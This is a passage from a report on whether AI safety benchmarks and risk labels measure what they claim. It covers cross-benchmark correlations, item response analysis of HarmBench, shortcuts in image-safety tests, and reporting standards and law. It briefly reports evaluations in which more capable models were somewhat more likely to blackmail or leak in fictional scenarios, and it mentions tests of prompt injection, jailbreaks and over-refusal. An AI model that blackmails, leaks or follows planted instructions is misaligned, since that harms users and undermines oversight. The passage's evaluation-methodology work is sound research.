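The first four types pass and the other six fail, but fraud passing and malware failing is weak evidence that the two differ. Fraud passes by only 0.029, while a single correlation of 0.84 from 13 models has a 95% interval from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every pair uses the same 13 models.

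The high figures in the right-hand column show that a model's fraud score on one benchmark predicts its scores for other harms almost as well as it predicts its fraud score on other benchmarks. The altered models probably contribute to this, since a model that complies with everything ranks as unsafe on every harm, which raises all the correlations. Among ordinary chat models, the types of harm might be easier to tell apart, but the benchmarks might also agree less.

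The failures for privacy, political campaigning and hate are much larger. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. Some prompts ask how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information. One scorer marks any substantial explanation as unsafe, while another marks only step-by-step instructions as unsafe. The researchers also matched the categories by name, so two benchmarks may have tested different things under "privacy". Either way, a score from one of these benchmarks can't support a company's claim about privacy in general.

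### Benchmarks that share a concept

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning on a much larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four with formatting problems, which left 48. Nobody had validated most of these benchmarks, so the researchers had no trusted measure to compare them with and instead tested whether benchmarks in the same group rank models alike.

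Benchmarks of general abilities mostly ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. If two bias benchmarks rank the same models in unrelated orders, a developer can choose the one that favours its own model and truthfully report a good result on bias.

The ability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly with reasoning benchmarks as with one another, so they passed the convergent test but failed the discriminant one. Agreement among the benchmarks in a group is therefore not enough to show that they measure the ability the group is named for.

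Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were much easier to separate. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. This is evidence that over-refusal benchmarks measure something refusal benchmarks miss, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests.

The format of a benchmark also strongly influenced how it ranked models. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which models write their own answers. Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks of refusal, reasoning or comprehension correlate from whether they share a concept and whether they share a format. Shared format had twice the weight of shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they defined format only by whether a benchmark uses a judge model, shared concept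 no longer improved the prediction. Concept and format are hard to separate completely because judge models score most of the refusal benchmarks but few of the others.

Gringras tested format more directly by giving models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, measured safety rose by 4.8 percentage points on a bias benchmark and 19.6 points on a sycophancy benchmark. The scoring method also changed, from recording the chosen option to asking a judge model, so the increases can't be attributed to removing the options alone. A developer who switched formats between two versions of a model could still mistake such an increase for an improvement in safety.

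Desai and colleagues also found two benchmarks that seem to be in the wrong group. BBQ tests for social bias with questions that the text doesn't answer. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also reason poorly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Recent commercial model releases often report no other bias benchmark, so an apparent fall in bias may partly reflect better reasoning.

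The other case, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from attributes such as age, race and education, and penalizes them when predictions differ between groups. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may therefore score worse. Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks. The same check supported OR-Bench's existing label as a test of over-refusal, so the check doesn't reject every label.

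### When safety scores follow general ability

Concern about overlap between safety and capability benchmarks became prominent in 2024, when *Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) reported that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability scores. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score and claim progress on safety without having worked on it.

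A correlation with ability isn't always a flaw. For example, warning someone not to mix bleach and ammonia requires knowing that they make a toxic gas. The correlation is a problem when the score is supposed to measure something beyond ability. Researchers can test whether it does by removing the part of each ranking that ability predicts and correlating what is left.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks for AI agents with their scores on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, which served as measures of ability. It used up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The relation between ability and safety varied too much to say that safety scores in general either are or aren't measures of ability. On R-Judge, where models judge whether records of agents at work are unsafe, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged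 over safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records correctly called safe. In fictional scenarios that tested for blackmail and leaking, more able models were somewhat more likely to do these things. The correlation between ability and safe behaviour was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models.

The agent benchmarks also ranked the same models very differently. The table shows scores for four of the 18 models that completed all three main tests. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

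| Model | Calls safe records safe (R-Judge) | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Does not complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. A small model might score well partly because it uses tools poorly. That can't fully explain the result, since another weak model, Mistral Nemo, scored only 0.35. Reporting refusals separately from failed attempts would show how much of the high score comes from each.

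These benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can all be valid despite low agreement. But the low agreement means nobody should use one in place of another as a general measure of how safe an agent is.

One comparison did produce convergent evidence. Across 19 models, after adjustment for ability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate jailbreak test. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The interval, which allows for similarities between models from the same developer, runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the link is probably real but its strength is very uncertain. Both tests use judge models from OpenAI, which could have inflated the correlation, but using a different judge for AgentHarm lowered it only to 0.67.

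### Does one score stand for one attribute?

Correlations between benchmarks don't show whether the questions within a benchmark measure the same thing. Stewart and colleagues therefore used item response theory, the method Land and Bikel used to find suspect labels, to examine whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Stewart and colleagues took the published results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Two judge models had scored each response, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave a perfect score. Models passed 67% of the HarmBench items. They passed 92% to 94% of the items in HELM Safety's three other sets of harmful requests, which left too few failures to reveal a pattern.

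If a single tendency explains the results, one number per model should predict which items it passes. The version with several tendencies is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})\Big)$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is model $i$'s strength on tendency $k$, $b_{jk}$ is how much of it item $j$ demands, and $a_{jk}$ is how strongly the item depends on it. With only one tendency, this is a simpler form of the curve that Land and Bikel fitted.

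A version with more adjustable numbers always fits existing data better, so Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits and scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the version gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better.

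| Version | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Every item gets the overall pass rate of 67% | 0.634 | 53% |
| One tendency, basic form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One tendency, best form | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three named tendencies | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven tendencies, one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row and the last column follow from the published figures. The three named tendencies correspond to direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The version with these three tendencies beat the best single tendency in all five splits. The version with seven was barely better and needed many more numbers.

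Strength on copyright correlated at only 0.451 with strength on direct requests and 0.603 with strength on requests inside a scenario, while those two correlated with each other at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song or book depends mostly on what a model memorized in training, not on whether it recognizes a request as harmful.

Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from scenarios helped much less, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293 for a single tendency. Stewart and colleagues stress that a difference remains. For many purposes, though, a score without these items would probably be a reasonable measure of refusal, while the current score, in which a quarter of the items concern copyright, is a poor one.

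Desai and colleagues ran a related test on pairs of benchmarks, checking whether one number per model predicted results on both benchmarks about as well as a separate number for each. One number was usually enough for two ability benchmarks. It worked less well for two safety benchmarks of the same concept, and worst for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark.

### Comparing equally safe models

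A second method, differential item functioning, comes from research on fairness in exams. If boys and girls with the same overall ability in mathematics do differently on one question, that question may depend on something else, such as knowledge of football. The method compares only people of similar ability, so overall differences between the groups don't affect the result.

Stewart and colleagues applied it to 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by overall refusal score and compared the developers within each band. If HarmBench measured only refusal, the developer should make no difference within a band, but it did on 13 items.

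A combined score can produce such differences by itself. Suppose two models each pass 70 of 100 items. The first refuses nearly all copyright requests but helps with some hacking requests, and the second does the reverse. Because their totals match, the copyright items seem to favour the first model's developer, and the hacking items seem to favour the second's. Comparing the models on the copyright items alone would show that they simply differ in how they handle copyright.

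When Stewart and colleagues matched models on separate scores for direct requests, scenarios and copyright, the number of flagged items fell from 13 to 1. This fits the explanation that the single score had mixed several behaviours, but doesn't prove it. Each narrower score is calculated from the items under test, so matching on it can hide a real difference between developers. With only 11 models in one group, the test could also miss moderate differences.

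### Scores without the intended skill

A team can also check whether someone could score well without doing what the test is about. One simple check is to calculate the score of a model that always gives the same answer. On R-Judge, where 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

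Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored on R-Judge did worse than they would have by giving the same answer for every record, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records avoids this problem, because a constant answer then scores 0.5.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) looked for subtler shortcuts in six benchmarks that test whether models recognize danger in images. In one of them, MSSBench, the same request can be safe in one scene and unsafe in another. For example, a user may ask for the best camera settings for moving trains while looking down on a rail yard or while standing on the track, and the model is supposed to notice when the user is on the track.

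Researchers tested a rule that ignores the scene and calls an image unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels. The rule was right on 82.3% of the 1,200 chat cases in MSSBench. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 88.4%. The rule works because the benchmark's creators took safe images from an existing photo collection and unsafe ones from the web, where the files tended to be larger.

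The labels may all be correct, but a high score doesn't show that a model understands danger, because image size could produce the same score. Whether the models used this shortcut is not established by the finding, and when Barrios and Barrios gave every image the same dimensions, the two models that were best at ranking scenes by risk did almost as well as before. The researchers also released 88 pairs with matching image sizes, on which the image-size rule is right half the time, no better than chance. The 14 open models ranked somewhat differently on these pairs than on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

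Some models can do well on another benchmark, HoliSafe, without seeing the images. Given only the request, one model ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 91% of the time, and seven of the 14 open models did better without the image than with it. Recognizing danger from the words is a real skill when a request openly mentions something dangerous, but the score doesn't show that a model understood the image. Running a benchmark with the supposedly essential part removed takes little effort and can reveal this kind of problem before anyone publishes a score.

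### What a low correlation can mean

Two safety benchmarks with the same name may correlate weakly for several reasons, and only some of them count against the benchmarks.

| Possible reason | What to check |
|---|---|
| Random error in one or both scores | The reliability of each score across models |
| Models that hardly differ, or a test that nearly all of them pass | The spread of scores, and whether weaker models change the result |
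| Different parts of a broad concept | The two definitions and the items under each |
| A score that follows something else | Correlations with other concepts, and shortcuts |
| Too few independent models | An interval that allows for models from the same developer being alike |

Spearman's formula helps assess the first reason, random error. Privacy rankings from different benchmarks correlated at 0.290. If their true correlation were 0.84, the level observed for fraud, random error could reduce it to 0.290 only if the privacy scores had a reliability of about 0.34. Reliability that low is possible but would itself be a serious fault.

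The third reason is harder to judge. Desai and colleagues suggest that some safety concepts may combine parts that don't have to rise and fall together, in which case weak correlations don't show that a measure is poor. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, works this way. It adds up five signs, including heartbeat and breathing, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't move together. Similarly, one privacy benchmark might test whether a model reveals personal data from its training, and another whether it helps users spy on people. Both could be valid even if their scores are unrelated. But then "privacy" is too broad a name for either score, and anyone who combines them has to justify the weights, as for any index.

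High correlations can also mislead. Scores on two benchmarks may agree because the benchmarks use the same judge model, contain similar prompts or both depend on general ability. This is why Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring more than one trait by more than one method.

Small samples of models seriously limit all of this research. Wang and colleagues first compared R-Judge and AgentHarm on seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at not flagging safe records as unsafe were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The 95% interval for a correlation of −0.64 from seven models runs from about −0.94 to 0.22, which includes zero. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

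Even 18 models provide fewer than 18 independent cases, because models from one company share training data and methods, and some are smaller versions of others. Leaving out each of the eight developers in turn changed the estimate from 0.02 to values between −0.22 and 0.39. Desai and colleagues allowed for this dependence between models by resampling whole families, and their main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024. The 81 models on HELM Safety are also a collection of what was available, so Stewart and colleagues limit their conclusions to those models.

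### Tests against harm outside the benchmark

Predictive evidence would show that models with worse scores go on to do more harm. Such evidence is scarce. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that few tried to relate their scores to an outside standard. One exception they name is MEDFAIR, which links measures of fairness in medical AI to established measures of clinical performance. They also point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the two are related. Wang and colleagues compared their benchmarks with three outside tests, but say that these tests don't estimate harm in actual use.

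A modest step in this direction is to look at what a user would receive. Barrios and Barrios asked two small models the MSSBench questions without any mention of safety. When the researchers had earlier asked for a safety label, both models had given the more dangerous scene a higher risk in at least 92% of the pairs. In their ordinary answers, one warned of a risk in 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones. The other warned in about a quarter of each. Asked about photographing trains from the track, both gave advice on shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track. A label can thus show that a model registers danger without showing that the user will hear about it. (The two prompts differed, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much a model knows and leaves out.)

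Yu and colleagues sketch what a full link to harm might involve. They start from a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of copyright tests and estimate the yearly legal cost to a medium-sized platform:

$$0.006 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \times 3{,}600{,}000 \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000$$

Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate, the share of users' requests that try to get round the safeguards, the share of failures that lead to legal action, the number of requests a year and the average damages. They round the result to $10,000 and present it as an illustration. Someone could check this prediction against actual payments, but the calculation isn't evidence that the benchmark predicts them. Its weakest step is the first, which assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's.

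In a proper predictive test, researchers would record the benchmark scores of several models before release. After release, people who don't know the scores would label a random sample of real conversations from each model. The researchers could then check whether the scores predict the rate of harmful responses better than general ability does, or at all. Severe harms are too rare to measure in a sample of ordinary size, so the first tests would have to cover more common harms, such as bad advice to people in distress.

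The main obstacle to this testing is access to data on real use. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who often didn't know whether anyone used their work. Those in industry said that their safety evaluations relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. The people with data on real use therefore have little reason to check public scores against it, and it is rarely available to those who publish the scores. The study has too few interviews to show how common this is.

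Release decisions create a further difficulty. If companies hold back the models with the worst scores, researchers can observe only models that did fairly well, and a narrower range weakens the correlation. *A novel method for expediting the development of patient-reported outcome measures* mentions this problem, called range restriction, as one reason why a sound measure may fail to predict. With $r$ as the correlation among all models and $u$ as the spread of scores among released models divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation among released models is

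$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation across all models is 0.70 and the released models have half the spread in scores, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.44. They can correct for this if developers also share the scores of the models they held back.

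## What researchers are asked to report, and what they do report

Most of the checks described so far need information that only the people who made the labels have, such as the instructions, the raw answers and the number of raters. If they don't publish it, nobody else can tell a careful dataset from a careless one. Several groups have therefore written standards for what dataset makers and AI developers should disclose. None of them requires the labels to reach a minimum level of agreement.

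### What the standards require

Two influential proposals from 2018 ask dataset makers to document their work. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, asks for a description of the raters, including their age, gender, native language and relevant training. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a longer questionnaire about why a dataset exists, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, note that such templates concentrate on bias, raters' backgrounds and intended use. They found no checklist that covers quality control as a whole.

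People answer these questionnaires in prose, which software can't easily search. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides such documentation into named fields. Six fields of its format, Croissant-RAI, concern labelling: the protocol, the platform, the number of labels per item, the raters' demographics, any labelling software, and an analysis of the labels, which can include disagreement. The entry for DICES, for example, gives its raters' gender, generation and race and mentions that the researchers removed some raters.

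All six fields take free text, even the one for the number of labels per item. A program can find datasets that describe their raters, but it can't pick out those with an alpha above 0.6, because no field is reserved for a coefficient. It also can't tell whether the text in a field belongs there. For example, Jain and colleagues also print an entry for ROOTS, a large collection of text for training language models. The biases field in that entry describes safety ratings of conversations, which ROOTS doesn't contain. The text appears to come from the DICES entry.

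The most specific demands concern tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers report such tests. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. Six criteria concern the raters, whom STREAM calls graders.

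| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number of graders and how the developer recruited them |
| Grading by people | Content of the instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer and the method for settling disagreements |
| Agreement among people | Whether agreement was high | A coefficient, or a reason for having none and a description of the disagreements |
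| Judge model | Name of the base model | Any changes to it |
| Grading by the judge | Instructions and how the judge assesses answers | An example prompt, and whether the score combines several gradings |
| Validation of the judge | Whether the developer compared it with experts, with another judge or with nothing | A measure of agreement and the share of answers compared, or a reason for not validating |

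Some of these demands are easy to meet. A developer gets half a point for writing that agreement was high, and can get full credit for an unvalidated judge by briefly explaining why it wasn't validated. Comparing the judge with another judge also counts as validation, although both may make the same mistake. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can score full marks if the report gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

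STREAM also covers validity, and requires more information about it than most safety benchmarks provide. The developer has to name the capability and threat a test is about, justify the test as a measure of that capability, and state which scores would show that the danger is present or absent. The developer must also say whether it chose those scores before or after running the test.

The closest thing to a numerical minimum is advice on sample size. Klie and colleagues recommend labelling about 500 items more than once, which is enough to estimate a kappa or alpha of 0.80 to within 0.05 when the classes are fairly balanced. If only 2% of responses are unsafe, the same precision takes more than 7,000 responses.

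### What the law requires

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose a systemic risk. But neither the Act nor the main official standards set a minimum quality for the labels that scores are based on.

| Text | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Data for training and testing high-risk systems must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
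| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them by standardized, state-of-the-art methods | Has applied since August 2, 2025 |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Organizations should document their test sets and metrics and show that a system is valid and reliable | Voluntary, published in 2023 |
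| ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality | Organizations choose quality measures and targets for their data, including labels | Voluntary, first parts published in 2024 |

An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the dates for Article 10, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 10 will probably apply to few of the labels discussed in this report, because it covers uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, which usually don't include general chatbots. Article 55 is more relevant, since it covers safety tests of the most capable models, but it leaves open what counts as a state-of-the-art way to grade a response. Whether labels are "free of errors" also depends on whose idea of harm they should follow.

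Requiring developers to publish their definition of harm and the raw counts would be easier to justify than a legal minimum for kappa or alpha. A minimum would be a poor remedy because the same raters can pass or fail depending on how common harm is in the sample. With the raw counts, regulators could calculate whichever coefficient suits the case.

### What papers report

Three surveys show how often researchers publish the basic facts about their labels. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which used people to create or check the data. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people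 judged longer texts written by AI; 26 of those papers were about safety and jailbreaks.

| Reported | Klie and colleagues | Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among raters | 52% | 40% | 46% |
| Number of raters | Not given | 63% | 77% |
| Guidelines | 60% | 34% | 52% |
| Method for settling disagreements | 54% | 24% | 31% |
| Training of raters | 18% | 19% | Not given |

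(In the middle column, the figures for agreement, rater numbers and disagreements follow from the published counts. Another row of the same published table implies that over 99% of tasks report an agreement value, which can't be right if most of them name no measure.)

The surveys used different definitions, which explains some of the gaps. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted guidelines only if someone could repeat the labelling with them, while Klie and colleagues also accepted a description of the categories or a picture of the interface. Some rates are also rough. When two people checked the same tasks for usable guidelines, their alpha was only 0.33. Klie and colleagues had a single expert code all their papers, so they can't report agreement.

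Agreement between raters isn't always relevant, for example when a task has only one rater. But of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed that had more than one rater, only 51% reported it. The other researchers may have measured agreement without reporting it, but readers can't tell.

Papers that report agreement often leave out what readers need to interpret it. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement coefficients, and about half of the papers gave the value without comment. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 17% of papers stated how many items the coefficient was based on, and none calculated beforehand how many items they needed. The typical paper reported 7 of the 20 details on Mei and colleagues' list, even though they gave credit for any information at all. They would expect about 15 or 16, since some details don't apply to every study.

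Papers report error rates even less often. Klie and colleagues found that 18% of papers that used human labelling gave one. A published rate can also be far off. The team that built TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, places and organizations, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. The two groups probably applied different standards or noticed different mistakes. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the first estimate is about 4% to 10%. An error rate therefore needs a description of who checked the labels and by what rules.

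Reporting has improved. The share of tasks with a named agreement measure rose from 34% in 2018–2021 to 42% in 2022–2025, and the share with usable guidelines rose from 20% to 40%. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences in the field, began asking authors to complete a checklist that covers labelling. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial jump in reporting that year, and the upward trend flattened afterwards. The checklist may still have helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without it, and a similar checklist at another conference in 2021 may already have changed reporting habits.

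Researchers who collect labels to build a dataset report more about their labelling than those who collect labels to evaluate a model, and this gap persisted throughout the period. The gap matters for safety research because a model's published score often depends on labels collected for evaluation.

### What developers report about their own models

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a report, often called a system card, that includes the results of safety tests. McCaslin and colleagues say that these reports frequently omit basic details of method. One of their examples is OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model. OpenAI had rewritten ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, with open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The new version may well be a better test, but a person or a model has to judge the answers, whereas software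 can mark multiple-choice answers against a key. Readers therefore need to know how closely the grader agrees with experts.

Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail developers give on seven social effects of their models, including bias, privacy and harmful content. They scored 186 reports released with models and 248 later sources from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison favors the outsiders, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for each topic, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. Still, an average below 1 means that developers typically offered a vague remark or nothing.

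Only 8% of the developers' reports gave any information about the work of the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't supply this information, because they don't know whom a company hired, how many, or what it told them.

Interviews with ten people from organizations that develop models suggest why. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Ten interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but it is consistent with what some companies have reported. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

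### A worked report

No single standard covers everything a reader needs to judge a risk label, but the standards' combined requirements fit on about a page. Suppose a team wants to measure how often a chatbot gives practical help with injuring someone. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | "Unsafe" means that the response gives practical help with injuring a person, beyond general safety advice. Raters see the request but label only the response. The full instructions are attached. |
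| Raters | Eight paid raters, fluent in English, with six hours of training, and one emergency physician. None of them works for the developer. |
| Sample | 6,000 responses, drawn at random from one month of ordinary use in English. Two of the eight raters labelled each response independently. |
| Counts | Both raters flagged 90 responses, only one flagged another 60, and neither flagged the remaining 5,850. |
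| Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha is 0.74 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.81). Percent agreement is 99%. |
| Agreement on the unsafe class | 75% (95% interval 69% to 81%) |
| Adjudication | The physician read all 150 flagged responses and a random 600 of the others, in mixed order and without seeing the earlier labels. She called 115 of the 150 unsafe, and 1 of the 600. |
| Result | 2.1% of responses are unsafe (95% interval about 1.7% to 2.9%). |
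| Judge validation | The judge model's version and prompt are attached. By the physician's labels, it catches 81% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1.2% of safe ones. Its alpha with a human rater is 0.66. |
| Validity evidence | Five outside experts listed kinds of dangerous help before they saw the definition, and the team added one that it had missed. Adding an apology to 100 unsafe responses changed the judge's label on 4. Nobody has tested whether the rate predicts injuries. |
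| Limits of the claim | The result holds for this chatbot, in English, in that month. It does not cover fraud, privacy or bias. The judge should not decide about individual users without human review. |

The counts let a reader recalculate the rest. The raters disagreed on 60 of 6,000 responses, or 1.00%. They flagged 2% of the time, so random flagging would have produced disagreement on 3.92%. That gives

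$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.0100}{0.0392} = 0.74$$

For the unsafe rate, the physician's sample has to represent all 5,850 responses that nobody flagged. The one unsafe response among the 600 stands for about ten, so the estimate is

$$\frac{115 + 1 \times 5850/600}{6000} = \frac{125}{6000} = 2.1\%$$

That one response is also the weakest part of the result. Finding 1 missed response in 600 is compatible with a total between almost none and about 54, which accounts for most of the gap between 2.1% and the upper limit of 2.9%. Paying the physician to read more unflagged responses would therefore improve the estimate more than training the raters further.

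The judge's figures need the same weighting. The judge flagged 101 of the 115 unsafe responses that the raters had flagged, and it missed the one that they had missed. It therefore caught 101 of 116 unsafe responses (87%) in the physician's sample, but only about 101 of 125 (81%) in the full set. It also flagged an estimated 72 safe responses, so about four in ten of its flags are wrong. A company could use the judge to follow the monthly rate if it corrects for the judge's errors, but it shouldn't suspend a user because of a single flag.

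STREAM covers much of this report, including the raters' qualifications, the method of adjudication and the validation of the judge. However, it doesn't require an interval for the agreement coefficient, a separate figure for the unsafe class or a check of responses that nobody flagged. For a rare harm, those three entries are the most useful for judging whether to believe the result.

### Cost, privacy, dangerous details and box-ticking

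Mei and colleagues concede that documentation adds work and that researchers in a fast-moving field may reasonably put speed first. But writing the report takes much less work than the labelling. McCaslin and colleagues drafted example answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, whereas Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 of staff time on labelling and adjudicating just 72 tasks. A team that can't afford to label 6,000 responses twice can label fewer and publish a wider interval, which costs nothing extra, so that readers can tell how much to rely on the result.

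Rater privacy is a more difficult problem, because the details that help readers interpret a label can also identify the person who gave it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive information that a study doesn't need. Yet one of the papers they cite as an example of thorough reporting, by Haber and colleagues, lists the ethnicities of 14 raters, several of which apply to only one person. Someone who knows that a friend worked on the project might recognize them and learn that they spent weeks reading online abuse. A team can lower this risk by publishing totals for each trait separately, merging groups of one or two, and leaving out traits irrelevant to the task. With eight raters, as in the worked report, it may be best to publish almost no demographic details.

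Some test material, such as a question about modifying a virus or a high-scoring answer to it, could help a reader who wants to cause harm. STREAM allows developers to black out such passages. For other sensitive details, they can show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust an institution whose evidence they can't see, which is a loss but better than trusting the developer alone. The exception shouldn't extend to agreement among graders, because publishing a statistic such as alpha wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

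Finally, people can fill in a form without thinking about it. Mei and colleagues note that authors complete conference checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. Mistakes get through easily, as their own paper shows. It offers a model paragraph for reporting a labelling study, with their own study as the example. The paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, while the methods section gives 81% and 0.51. For multiple-choice questions, the paragraph gives a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3, and the methods section gives 0.46 to 0.52. A reviewer who only checks whether the paper reports agreement would accept either version.

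McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent empty answers by asking concrete questions, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking how the developer built the test. Concrete questions are harder to evade, but a specific answer can still be wrong. Klie and colleagues recommend that dataset makers also publish each rater's original labels, which lets others recalculate the coefficient and look for patterns in the disagreements. Code numbers can replace the raters' names. If the responses are too dangerous to publish, the team can release the labels without the text, and outsiders can still check every agreement figure in the report.
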